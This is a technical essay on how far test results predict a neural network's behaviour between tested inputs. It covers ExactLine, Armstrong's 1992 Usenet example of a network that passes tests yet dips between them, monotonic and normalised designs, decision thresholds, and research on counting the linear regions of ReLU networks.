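The weighted sum of each unit in the first layer changes at a constant rate along the segment. If the sum is a at one end and b at the other, with opposite signs, it reaches zero a fraction a/(a − b) of the way from the first end. ExactLine cuts the segment at each of these points. Within each piece, no first-layer unit switches, so the weighted sums in the second layer also change at a constant rate, and the algorithm repeats the calculation there. After the last layer, it has divided the segment into pieces on which the whole network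 is linear. The output at any point is a weighted average of the outputs at the two ends of its piece.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and an additional premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + 1.0 × income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

A 20-year-old earning $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady rises in between. Over those ten years, the first weighted sum rises from −1 to 2, so it reaches zero a third of the way through. The second falls from 4 to −2 and reaches zero two-thirds of the way through.

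| Age | Income ($1,000s) | Score | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

These four rows give the network's output at every moment of the ten years. Suppose we add a second layer with one unit, ReLU(score − premium). Its weighted sum at the four points is −4, −2, 1 and 2. The sum reaches zero two-thirds of the way through the middle piece, so the unit switches on there and adds one more bend, at an age of about 25.6.

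On the tent network, ExactLine finds the bends at 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. Running the network at those points and at the two ends, five runs in all, gives the height of the peak, which the original eleven tests could not determine. This requires neither a margin nor a value for L.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also applied ExactLine to a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They varied the distance to an approaching aircraft in a head-on encounter. At every evenly spaced sample within one range of distances, the network advised a weak left turn. The algorithm found a strip between those samples where the network advised a strong left turn.

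With d units in each of l layers, the number of pieces can be as large as d to the power l. In practice, the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, because most units don't switch along a given segment. However, it covers only that segment, which can span the whole range if the network has a single input variable. With two or more variables, almost all possible inputs lie off any line the tester chooses.

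### Designing a network so that tests bound it

In a message to a Usenet discussion group, *Re: Characterizing learnable functions* (Armstrong, 1992), the University of Alberta computer scientist William Armstrong asked whether anyone knew a straightforward way to bound a network's values throughout the regions between test points. He expected a Lipschitz bound calculated from the weights to be "uselessly large", and proposed making the network monotonic instead.

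Six days later, in *Re: Reducing Training time vs Generalisation* (1992), Armstrong wrote that he believed networks could be made as safe as any digital circuit "and a lot safer than programs", and might become the method of choice for aircraft control. He was describing what careful design could achieve, and the same message includes his example of a continuous network that passes its tests but misbehaves between them. He had already warned, in *Re: Correctness of NNs* (1992), that testing alone is never enough, because a table that only stores the right answers to the test cases will pass every test.

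His method divides the input space into parts and, within each part, forces the output either never to fall or never to rise as a given input increases. The outputs at tested points then limit what the outputs between them can be. Suppose a network has two inputs that each run from 0 to 1, and its output never falls as either increases. If it returns 2 at (0, 0) and 5 at (1, 1), every output in the square lies between 2 and 5. If the output instead never rises as the second input increases, the points to test are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two tests are enough for each box, however many inputs there are. But tighter bounds need smaller boxes, and the number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

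Bishop and colleagues applied the same reasoning to conventional code two decades later, so monotonicity is not special to networks. They had to prove that existing code was monotonic, whereas Armstrong wanted to build monotonicity in. He used adaptive logic networks, which are logic circuits that learn. As he explained in *Re: Control for flying robots?* (1992), the designer converts each input into on-off signals such as "x is at least 2.7". As x rises, these signals can turn on but never off, and in a circuit of AND and OR gates, turning a signal on never turns the output off. The circuit outputs only yes or no, so to get a number the user tests a series of candidate values, halving the remaining range each time.

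Armstrong doubted that anyone could do the same for ordinary multilayer networks, because every output depends on a mixture of positive and negative weights. One solution is to forbid negative weights. The output of a ReLU network without them never falls as an input rises, but its slope never decreases either, so the network can't represent a curve that levels off. Adding units that take the minimum of several values removes that restriction.

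David DeMers of the University of California, San Diego, agreed in *Re: Reducing Training time vs Generalisation* (DeMers, 1992) that dividing the input space this way can work, but objected that nobody can guarantee a safe result without some knowledge of the true function. If the correct output rises and then falls within a box, forcing the network to be monotonic there makes its output predictable but wrong. Scott Fahlman, whose comments Armstrong answered the next day, pointed out that a designer could clip any output that fell outside the range of the training data. He also noted that bounded outputs are not always safer. An aircraft controller that follows a smooth curve beyond the training values may be safer than one that turns sharply enough to snap off the wings.

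### Averaging instead of adding

John Platt, then at the company Synaptics, answered Armstrong's original question within a day or so. His proposal in *Interpolation and neural networks* (Platt, 1992), which he credits to earlier work by Moody and Darken and by Stockbro, concerns networks of local units. Each unit responds strongly to inputs near its own centre and weakly or not at all to others. If fⱼ(x) is the response of unit j and wⱼ is its weight, such a network normally adds the contributions:

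output = Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(x)

Platt recommends dividing by the total response:

output = Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(x) ÷ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

The output is an average of the units' weights, with each weight counted in proportion to its unit's response. If no response is negative and at least one is above zero, the output must therefore lie between the smallest and largest weights of the units that respond. Suppose two units have weights 2 and 5 and respond to an input with 0.9 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 5.8, which is larger than either weight, but the weighted average is about 3.4. If each unit responds only within a limited area, a tester can bound the output in any part of the input space from the weights of the units active there.

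This guarantee needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor monotonicity, and it follows from the stored weights without any tests. The weights can still be wrong. If training stores 50 where the right answer is 5, the bound is wide enough to include the error.

### Inputs, outputs and access

Continuity is useful only for inputs that can vary gradually, such as age and income. Suppose the loan network also took a code from 1 to 5 for the applicant's occupation. The network would be continuous between codes 1 and 2, but no applicant has an occupation of 1.5, and its output could change completely from one code to the next.

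The output also has to be a number. Schlüter and colleagues point out that a ReLU network that sorts inputs into classes needs an extra step to turn its continuous output into a choice, and the result of that step can jump. If a bank approves loans with a score of at least 0.5, and an applicant's score rises steadily with age and reaches 0.5 at 25, the decision switches from no to yes at that age. The collision-avoidance advice jumps for the same reason. A bound on the score still helps when the score is far from the threshold, but near the threshold a tiny change in input can reverse the decision.

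ExactLine, the decision tree and the bound on L all require the network's weights, so the fair comparison is with a program whose source code is available. With Armstrong's method, a tester can bound the outputs without seeing the weights, provided the designer has guaranteed monotonicity.

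## The view that neural networks are less predictable than programs

Armstrong wanted to build monotonicity into networks because he knew how badly a continuous network could behave between tests. In August 1992 he posted an example of such a network to the Usenet group where he had been arguing the point, to warn people using networks in medicine, engineering and the military. Most of the replies were about whether training would ever produce a network like that.

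### A network that passes at every whole number

Armstrong's network has one input and two hidden units. They are sigmoid units, the usual kind at the time, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The network computes

f(x) = 40 × (h₁ + h₂ − 1)

where the outputs of the two hidden units are

h₁ = 1/(1 + e^(40x − 10)) and h₂ = 1/(1 + e^(30 − 40x)).

The first unit drops from 1 to 0 around x = 1/4, and the second rises from 0 to 1 around x = 3/4. Outside the interval between these points, one unit is on and the bracket is close to 0. Inside it, both units are off, so the bracket is close to −1 and the output is close to −40.

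| Input x | First unit | Second unit | Output f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00000 | −0.0018 |
| 0.25 | 0.50000 | 0.00000 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | −39.996 |
| 0.75 | 0.00000 | 0.50000 | −20 |
| 1 | 0.00000 | 0.99995 | −0.0018 |

The output is even closer to zero at all the other whole numbers. Armstrong set the limit at 0.002, so the network passes at all of them, but its output at one half is about 22,000 times larger than anything those tests would reveal.

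The slope is steepest at 1/4 and 3/4. A sigmoid with an input weight of 40 has a maximum slope of 40/4 = 10, and the output weight of 40 raises this to 400. With tests at whole numbers, no input is more than 0.5 from a test, so the basic guarantee allows the output to stray by up to 400 × 0.5 = 200, while the network actually strays by 40.

Better tests would have caught this fault easily, because the output breaks the limit for almost all inputs between 0 and 1. Even at an input of 0.1, the output is about −0.1. Armstrong accepted that testing on a fine enough grid would establish safety if the weights were bounded, but ten inputs with 1,000 levels each would need 1000¹⁰ tests. His example concerns steepness and the choice of tests rather than continuity, since the network is smooth.

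A ReLU network can do the same thing:

g(x) = −400 × [ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)]

The output is zero up to 0.4, falls to −40 at 0.5, rises back to zero at 0.6 and stays there. This is the earlier tent network turned upside down and made twice as wide. It has four linear pieces and is exactly zero at every whole number, so no tolerance is needed.

Anyone can add such a dip to a larger network by placing the three units alongside it and adding their output to the network's own output. The larger network then behaves as before except when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Armstrong called a hidden subnetwork of this kind a "neural net virus".

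### Whether training would produce it

Armstrong did not train his network. He argued that training would not change it, because backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error on the training examples, stops changing them once the error is at its minimum. To make the error exactly zero, he defined the correct output outside the interval from 0 to 1 as whatever his network returned. The ReLU version doesn't need this definition, because its error is already zero if the correct output at every whole number is zero.

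DeMers called the example "completely absurd" and asked what the training set was. Even if training would leave such a network unchanged, it would not necessarily produce one. Training normally starts from small weights, which keep each sigmoid on the nearly straight middle part of its curve. If all the training outputs are close to zero, nothing pushes the network towards slopes of 400. The day before, DeMers had similarly explained that networks generalize because a network with random starting weights is usually smooth, with bounded slopes, and training adapts it to the data.

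He and Armstrong agreed that continuity was not the explanation. Armstrong had pointed out that continuous functions can oscillate arbitrarily fast and still fit any finite training set in which no input has two different outputs. He thought a Lipschitz bound would justify some confidence, if anyone could find a reasonably small one. DeMers replied that such bounds can be very pessimistic.

Fahlman, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, described training sets that could produce a large excursion. In one, the correct output is zero everywhere except at two nearby points, where it is slightly higher. After long training, a network with two hidden units can fit these data with a curve that rises far above both points in the gap between them. It can also fit them with a flat plateau, and Fahlman said the usual training methods were more likely to find the plateau. To force the excursion,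 he adjusted the data so that the points would fit only the "ankle" of a sigmoid, where the curve begins to rise. A two-unit network then has to follow the curve up its steep part. With more hidden units, a plateau becomes possible again, and Fahlman expected training to prefer it.

He also recommended weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error that training is meant to reduce. In the ReLU example, halving the three output weights halves the depth of the dip and leaves the output at zero at every whole number. This lowers the penalty without worsening the fit, so weight decay favors shrinking the dip further.

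Armstrong doubted that weight decay could reach every part of the input space. He also warned that a network with many layers could produce a large excursion from fairly small weights if the layers' effects lined up. Fahlman answered that nothing in training pushes a network to do this unless the data require it. Armstrong replied that enough training points along a peaked curve would overwhelm the penalty. A stronger penalty might then flatten genuine peaks in parts of the input space with few training examples. This is a serious problem for a safety system, because emergencies are rare and the correct response to one may differ greatly from the correct response to ordinary conditions with similar inputs.

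Armstrong also pointed out that clipping the output to the range of the training outputs leaves unwanted swings within that range. If the training outputs run from −50 to 50, clipping would not change a dip to −40.

A small experiment from the previous month supports DeMers. Mike Black, another member of the group, trained two systems on the 1 and 2 times tables with 1 × 6 left out. According to Armstrong's reply to Black, an ordinary network trained by backpropagation gave an answer between 5 and 7, while Armstrong's own logic-network software gave about 35. Armstrong agreed that his networks did not interpolate. One missing product is weak evidence, but both systems learned from the same examples, so the difference came from how they learned.

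DeMers's objection weakens the example as a prediction about trained networks, but Armstrong's point about testing still holds, because passing at the whole numbers does not rule out the dip. How steep trained networks become has to be measured, and researchers have since found that ordinary training can produce image classifiers that change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice (adversarial examples). The objection also does not apply when someone sets the weights by hand.

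### From a score to an action

As the loan-approval example showed, a threshold can turn a continuous score into a decision that jumps. Suppose a car brakes when a network's score for "obstacle ahead" is at least 0.5. If one input scores 0.2 and another scores 0.8, continuity guarantees that the score passes through 0.5 somewhere on any path between them, and the action switches there. When a system picks the highest of several scores, the choice switches where the two leading scores cross.

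A bound on how fast the score can change restores part of the lost guarantee. If the score has Lipschitz constant L and a tested input scores m above the threshold, the action stays the same at every input closer than m/L. With L = 4 and a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 guarantees the same action for all inputs within 0.1, but a score of 0.52 guarantees it only within 0.005. When the system picks the action with the highest score, that score can fall while the second-highest rises, so the safe distance is the gap between them divided by 2L.

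A low Lipschitz constant does not make the action predictable between tests if the scores stay near the threshold. A score that zigzags between 0.4995 and 0.5005 with slopes of 1 crosses 0.5 a thousand times as the input goes from 0 to 1. A tester could easily miss this by recording only whether the car braked. Recording the scores would show that they are all within 0.0005 of the threshold, so no test establishes the action for inputs more than 0.0005 away.

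Thresholds remove much of the advantage that networks gain from continuity, but they don't make networks less predictable than programs, which use thresholds all the time. Sometimes the correct action itself changes abruptly, as the best choice of items did in the knapsack problem.

Sharp switches can also occur inside a network. Fahlman observed that in most networks trained by backpropagation, almost all the hidden units were saturated almost all the time, with outputs close to 0 or 1. He thought sharp thresholds could replace these units. Such a network is continuous, but in practice it behaves much like a program whose output jumps when it switches branches. This applies to sigmoid units but not to ReLU units, whose output keeps rising with their input once they are on.

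### Any table of values

A large enough network can reproduce any table of values on a grid. With one input, three ReLU units can form a tent that peaks at one grid point and falls to zero at its neighbours. If we build one tent for each grid point, set its height to the value we want there and add the tents together, the network returns the whole table. With d inputs, the tent for grid point c is

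ReLU(1 − (|x₁ − c₁| + … + |x_d − c_d|)/w)

where w is the grid spacing. Two ReLU units in an earlier layer compute each absolute value. The tent equals 1 at c and 0 at every other grid point, because any other grid point differs from c by at least w in some input.

The inputs to a digital computer form a very fine grid, so in principle a network can reproduce every output, including sudden jumps, of any program that takes a fixed number of numerical inputs and always returns a number. If a faulty program could pass a set of tests and then return something disastrous at an untested input, some network could do the same.

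DeMers gave a formula for the number of functions that agree with a set of test results when inputs and outputs are on-off values. With k inputs and N tests, the number is 2^(2^k − N). Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so even after 1,000 tests, 24 are untested, and 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different functions pass every test.

This argument is mainly about the choice of tests. A bound on a network's slope can rule out a fault at an untested input, though continuity alone can't. A network needs a slope of at least a million to return values that differ by 1 at inputs a millionth apart, so a tester who knows that the slope never exceeds 10 can rule out such a jump.

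Size also limits what a network can store. Armstrong noted that a complete table for images of 32 by 32 black-or-white pixels would need 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, which is physically impossible. Any real system for that task has to generalize from much less stored information. The worst cases are equally bad for networks and programs, so the comparison depends on which functions people produce in practice. Programmers tend to write code that behaves continuously, and according to DeMers, training tends to keep networks smooth.

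### Knowing where to look

Conventional software has an advantage because testers can read its code to see which inputs to try. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of automatic braking. In ordinary braking software, the designer decides in advance how the car should respond to its radar and speed readings, and reviewers can check the code against those decisions. The designer of a trained network makes no such explicit decisions. If conventional code contains the condition "speed > 30", a tester knows to try 29, 30 and 31. A ReLU unit also has a condition, but it typically depends on a weighted sum of many inputs, and nobody chose the weights for a reason a tester could look up.

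Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes this a general objection. Engineers can measure whether their tests have run every line of a program or taken every branch, but he argues that AI systems have no comparable criteria. The dip between 0.4 and 0.6 shows what difference this makes. A programmer might write a similar fault as:

```
if (x > 0.4 and x < 0.6)
    return -40
else
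    return 0
```

A tester who runs every line of the program has to try an input between 0.4 and 0.6, which exposes the fault. The closest equivalent for the ReLU network is to turn every unit both on and off. Tests at 0 and 1 do this, since no unit is on at 0 and all three are on at 1, but the network returns zero both times. Testing every activation pattern would expose the dip, but a large network has far too many patterns to test. Branch coverage has a similar weakness in programs, since two tests can take twenty independent branches both ways while covering only two of the 1,048,576 paths.

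Sifakis also says that testing is the only way to validate a network, whereas engineers can prove that a conventional system has no defect of a given kind. The claim about networks is too strong, because ExactLine computes a network's exact output along a whole line of inputs, and Zakrzewski's method bounds the output throughout a cell. But using such methods to validate a network requires a precise statement of what the output should be, and nobody can write one for many of the tasks given to networks, such as recognizing a pedestrian. As a partial substitute, Armstrong suggested calling an untested output satisfactory if it differs by no more than a set amount from the output at a neighbouring input. This criterion doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a system can meet it and still be consistently wrong.

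Another way to choose tests is to start with the hardest cases. Testers of self-driving cars often assume that a car that handles a critical situation will also handle an easier one, with fewer vehicles or more space between them. Sifakis reports that in simulations, AI driving systems can pass the harder scenario and fail the easier one. Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about conventional software, so this problem doesn't distinguish networks from programs. This problem and the lack of readable branches both concern the choice of tests, and neither depends on whether the output is continuous or how steep it is.

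Part of the case against networks is how often they fail. Lohn noted that in 2020 the best image classifiers were wrong on more than one image in 100, even when allowed five guesses. Safety standards for the most critical functions aimed for about one failure in 100 million hours for cars and one in a billion hours for aircraft. Even to meet a target of one failure in 1,000 hours, a classifier processing ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 0.99999997. Sifakis still considers a rate of one failure in 100 million hours impossible for AI components. One hundred million hours is about 11,400 years, so nobody could demonstrate that rate by running a single system, whether a network or a program.

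These failure rates support claims about how often a network fails, but not claims about how well its test results predict its behavior between test points. A classifier that gets one image in ten wrong could be quite predictable if its errors cluster in known places, and a far more accurate one could be less predictable if its errors occur at isolated points. The rates also reflect the difficulty of the task. According to Sifakis, machines could not recognize a pedestrian on a crowded street at all before machine learning.

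Lohn's own experiment gives some support to the opposite view. He altered 1,000 images in ten ways, including blurring, darkening and covering parts of them, each at ten levels of severity. He then ran five image classifiers on the results without retraining them. Accuracy usually fell gradually as the alterations became more severe, and he concluded that AI is less brittle than critics suggest. But average accuracy can fall gradually even when a classifier's answers to individual images change suddenly. If each image has its own level of blur at which the answer switches from right to wrong, and those levels are spread out, the average over 1,000 images will still fall smoothly.

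## How many linear pieces lie between tested inputs

When two tested inputs lie in the same linear region of a ReLU network, the outputs at those inputs determine the network's output everywhere on the straight line between them. This happens less often when a network has more regions, so researchers have tried to count the regions. The maximum possible number is extremely large for a deep network, but ordinary networks usually have far fewer.

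### Why each activation pattern gives one convex region

Each unit is either on or off, so N units have 2^N conceivable activation patterns. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove layer by layer that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region.

In a network with two inputs, a straight line separates the input points that turn a first-layer unit on from those that don't, because the unit is on when its weighted sum is above zero. Fixing each first-layer unit as on or off picks one side of each line. The region on the chosen side of every line is convex, because a straight segment between two points on the same side of a line can't cross that line.

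Inside that area, every first-layer unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum. Each second-layer unit's weighted sum is therefore a linear formula in the original inputs, so the unit cuts the area along another straight line. The resulting pieces are also convex, and the same argument applies to every later layer. After the last layer, the output in each piece is a single linear formula.

A second-layer unit's boundary is straight within each such area, but it can bend where it meets a first-layer line, because the formula changes there. These bends allow deep networks to have more regions than shallow ones.

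### Lines cutting a plane

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit contributes a line, and the lines cut the input plane into regions. Suppose the units are ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), so the lines are x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second line crosses the first, so it passes through both regions and splits each in two, making four. The third crosses both earlier lines at different points, so it passes through three regions and splits each in two, making seven. Three units have eight possible on/off patterns, but one can't occur because it would need x and y to be negative while x + y is greater than 1.

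In general, n lines produce at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, and they reach this number unless some are parallel or three meet at a point. With d inputs, the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For 64 units, this gives 2,081 regions with two inputs and 679,121 with four. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every pattern can occur.

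### How depth multiplies the pieces

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, showed how quickly the count can grow with depth. His example starts with a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

T(x) = 2x for x from 0 to 1/2, and 2(1 − x) for x from 1/2 to 1.

Three ReLU units in two layers compute the tent function, as ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)). If this network's output feeds into a second copy of the same network, the second copy produces two tents. The first copy's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, which produces one tent, and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1, which produces the other. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so k copies produce 2^(k−1) tents with 2^k linear pieces in total.

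Ten copies use 30 units and produce 512 teeth, or 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need 1,023 units to produce as many pieces, because each unit adds at most one bend. A tester who tried 513 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1 would get zero every time, even though the output reaches 1 between every pair of neighbouring tests.

This sawtooth has slopes of 1,024, and the doubling depends on every stage being steep. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the doubling doesn't occur when the tent is at most half as high. If the tent's peak is 0.4, the first copy's output never exceeds 0.4, so the second copy uses only its rising half. Two copies produce a single tent of height 0.32, and adding more copies shrinks it further.

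With several inputs, depth works like folding a sheet of paper before cutting it. A layer that computes |x| and |y| folds the plane along both axes, so that all four quarters land on one. Any boundary that later layers draw on that quarter then appears in all four. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used repeated folding to prove that a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L units, each at least d wide, can have at least

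⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Take two inputs and four layers of eight units. Each of the first three layers folds the plane into 4² = 16 matching cells, and the last layer cuts the folded sheet into 37 regions. The total is 16³ × 37 = 151,552. The same 32 units in a single layer can produce at most 529. Montúfar and colleagues also give the simple upper limit of 2^N for N units, which is about 4.3 billion here.

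### What ordinary networks do

These constructions need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of its pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that sufficiently small changes to the weights preserve every region, because every region has some volume. But this does not establish how small the changes must be, and training is unlikely to find such a narrow range of weights by chance.

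Hanin and Rolnick then asked how many regions a network with random weights has on average. They proved that the expected number of bends per unit of length along a line through the input space is at most a constant times the number of neurons, however the neurons are divided into layers. A neuron adds a bend each time its weighted sum of inputs crosses a level set by its bias. To add many bends, the sum must rise and fall repeatedly around that level. If the bias is random, this is likely only when the swings cover a wide range, which requires steep slopes. Most neurons therefore add only a few bends.

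The proof assumes that the weights and biases come from a continuous probability distribution, so any exact hand-built design has zero probability. It also assumes that the biases don't bunch too tightly around any value and that the average slopes of the weighted sums are bounded. These last two assumptions determine the constant. Networks usually satisfy all three assumptions when training starts if their layers are wide enough for their depth. But Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees the constant stays small as the weights change, so they measured what happens during training.

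Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Before training, the number of regions along a line almost exactly equaled the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value for all 20 passes through the data. The trained networks classified 95–98% of test images correctly, so the low counts didn't come from a failure to learn. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of regions along a line, which is the product of the layer widths after adding one to each. For three layers of 64 units, the bound is 65³ = 274,625, while Hanin and Rolnick's result suggests about 192 regions.

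Their second paper bounds the expected number of regions per unit of volume. For N units and d inputs, with N at least d, the bound is (TN)^d/d!, where T is a constant that again depends on the slopes and biases. This theorem also does not cover networks that reuse the same weights in several places, such as convolutional image networks, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

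Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units to memorize random yes-or-no labels for random points, a hard task that should increase the number of linear regions. They expected about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training and found that many. After 2,000 passes through the data, the number had grown by only a small factor. Some choice of weights would give the same network at least 34.7 million regions, according to the formula of Montúfar and colleagues.

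For images, the theorem does not rule out a huge number of regions. When a network has no more units than inputs, the bound is 2ᴺ, where N is the number of units, which is the same as the trivial limit. The theorem therefore allows a 96-unit network with 784 pixel inputs to have up to 2⁹⁶ regions, even though a line through its input space crosses only about 96 of them.

### Ways of counting

A program can count regions exactly by starting with the whole range of inputs as one region and adding the units one at a time. For each existing region, it calculates the new unit's weighted sum at the corners. If the sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, the unit's boundary splits the region in two. ExactLine does essentially this on a line, where the regions are segments and the corners are their ends. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions this way on lines and planes.

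Counting the regions takes more work as their number grows. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) notes that exact counting is NP-hard or #P-hard, depending on how a region is defined, even for networks with one hidden layer. Researchers therefore don't expect a method that is fast for every network.

Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimate the number of linear regions without listing them. They add random parity conditions, such as "an even number of units 3, 8 and 15 are on", and use a solver to check whether any activation pattern that the network can produce satisfies them all. Each condition removes about half of the patterns. If some pattern usually remains after 12 conditions, the network probably has more than 2¹¹ = 2,048 regions. Repeating the process gives lower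 bounds that hold with at least 95% probability.

Serra and Ramalingam tested their sampling method on MNIST networks with only 22 hidden units, small enough for another method to count the regions exactly. On networks with many regions, sampling was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting. A tester can use a lower bound to show that there are too many regions to visit, but needs an upper bound to show that there are few. Serra and Ramalingam also tighten earlier upper bounds by finding units that cannot switch between active and inactive over some or all of the inputs. This closed 98% of the gap between the old bound and the true count for hidden layers of 21 and 1 units, but none of it for two layers of 11.

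*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lists every region inside a chosen box. The software starts in one region and crosses each side into the neighbouring region until it finds no new ones. It repeats this for each layer. The largest reported counts are 2,149,855 regions for one layer of 64 units with five inputs and 2,294,901 for four layers of 32 units with four inputs. For image classifiers, the paper shows only two-dimensional views.

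Wei and colleagues conclude that depth greatly increases the number of regions. But they add layers without narrowing the existing ones, so their deeper networks also have more units. Comparing networks of 64 units each, taken from two of their experiments, gives a different result. All have four inputs, and the counts cover the box where each input runs from −1 to 1. The last column applies the one-layer maximum and the formula of Montúfar and colleagues.

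| Arrangement of the 64 units | Regions after training | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 188,312 | 679,121 |
| Two layers of 32 | 256,653 | at least 170 million |
| Four layers of 16 | 163,502 | at least 42 billion |

Depth raises the maximum possible number of pieces by a factor of more than 60,000 but has little effect on the actual number, as Hanin and Rolnick's theory predicts. Training changed the count more in some of Wei and colleagues' networks than in Hanin and Rolnick's. In a network with four residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, the count rose from 5,658 after 100 passes through the data to 21,263 after 5,000 passes. Without those connections, the count rose from 3,796 to 7,026.

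A complete list of regions and their boundaries can support a proof, because tests can then cover every region. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and uses them to prove that a control system settles at its resting point. The method trains a ReLU network to compute a quantity that should be zero at rest, positive everywhere else and falling as the system moves. A linear formula takes its lowest value in a region at one of the corners, so checking the corners is enough to establish that the quantity is positive. A separate calculation in each region checks that it falls. In one example, a network with eight units and two inputs had 16 regions, and the software found violations in ten of them, which it returned as new training examples.

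Exact counting is impractical for large networks, so researchers measure how densely the regions are packed near particular inputs. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, define a measure of this called local complexity. They typically place 50 points around an input, at a distance of 0.005 along 25 random perpendicular directions. They pass these points through the network and count the units whose weighted sum is positive for some points and negative for others. Each such unit has a boundary near the input. The method can miss boundaries that don't separate any of the points, and it becomes less reliable when deep layers distort the neighbourhood, so the distance has to be small. But it works on large networks, including ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and a small GPT-style language model.

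Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity around the data often falls, rises, then falls again late in training. During the final fall, the boundaries between regions move away from the training and test points and gather near the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another. In one MNIST network, this began after about 10,000 training steps. Hanin and Rolnick trained for 20 passes through MNIST, or about 9,400 steps at their usual settings, so they may have stopped before a similar change. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the units' values during training, weakened this pattern. In a ResNet18 trained with it on the full ImageNet collection of photographs, local complexity kept rising.

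This migration partly helps testers, because small changes to a typical input become more likely to stay within one region, where the output is easy to predict. But the regions become most crowded where the decision changes, which is also where Humayun and colleagues found the steepest slopes.

### Regions and program paths

A program with n independent branches in a row has 2ⁿ paths, which is also the upper limit on regions for a network with n units. The 96-unit network has only 4,608 regions, but this doesn't show that networks are much simpler than programs, because a program's branches may not be independent. If a program has two inputs and 96 branches, each of which checks which side of a fixed line the input is on, the rule for lines in a plane limits it to at most 4,657 of the 2⁹⁶ combinations of branches. A network with 96 inputs and 96 units in one layer, however, can produce all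 2⁹⁶ patterns.

Programs can also multiply paths as deep networks do, by branching on values they have already calculated. This one computes Telgarsky's sawtooth for inputs from 0 to 1:

```
repeat 10 times:
    if (x <= 0.5)
        x = 2*x
    else
        x = 2*(1 - x)
return x
```

It has 1,024 paths, one for each linear piece of the ten-copy network, and its output is just as hard to predict from tests.

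A single path can be harder to test than a region, because the inputs that follow it needn't form one convex piece and the output needn't be a linear function of them. But a program can have millions of paths and still behave predictably. Ten different numbers can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and a program that sorts them by comparing pairs needs at least one path for each order. Yet a correct sorting program never magnifies a change in its input under the distance Chaudhuri and colleagues use.

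### What a region count is worth to a tester

The result about lines is the most useful one for a tester. If a line crosses roughly one region per unit, a network with 10,000 units has about 10,000 linear pieces along that line, and a computer can find them all and calculate the exact output on each. If typical networks behaved like the sawtooth, this would be feasible only for the smallest networks.

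However, a low count doesn't make the output between tests predictable, because networks with the same regions can differ greatly in steepness. The count rises by one whether the slope changes from 1 to 1.001 or from 1 to 400. Armstrong's dip, rebuilt from ReLU units, reaches −40 with only four pieces. A network that approximates a gentle curve, by contrast, may use thousands of pieces whose slopes barely differ, and a tester could interpolate across them with very little error.

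Tests also reach very few regions once a network has more than two or three inputs. Ten thousand tests could reach less than half a percent of the 2,149,855 regions that Wei and colleagues found with five inputs. A tester who saw only the outputs would need six well-placed tests in each region to determine its formula, or about 12.9 million in all.

Even neighbouring images may lie in different linear regions. In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For 1,000 units, that is at most about 0.0015. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, changing one pixel by one step moves the image by about 0.004, which can be enough to cross a boundary. The distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so some regions are much larger or smaller than the average suggests,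 and random tests mostly land in the large ones. Wei and colleagues warn that sampling can systematically miss small regions close to the decision boundary, where missing one is most likely to matter.

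## How fast the output can change: estimating Lipschitz constants

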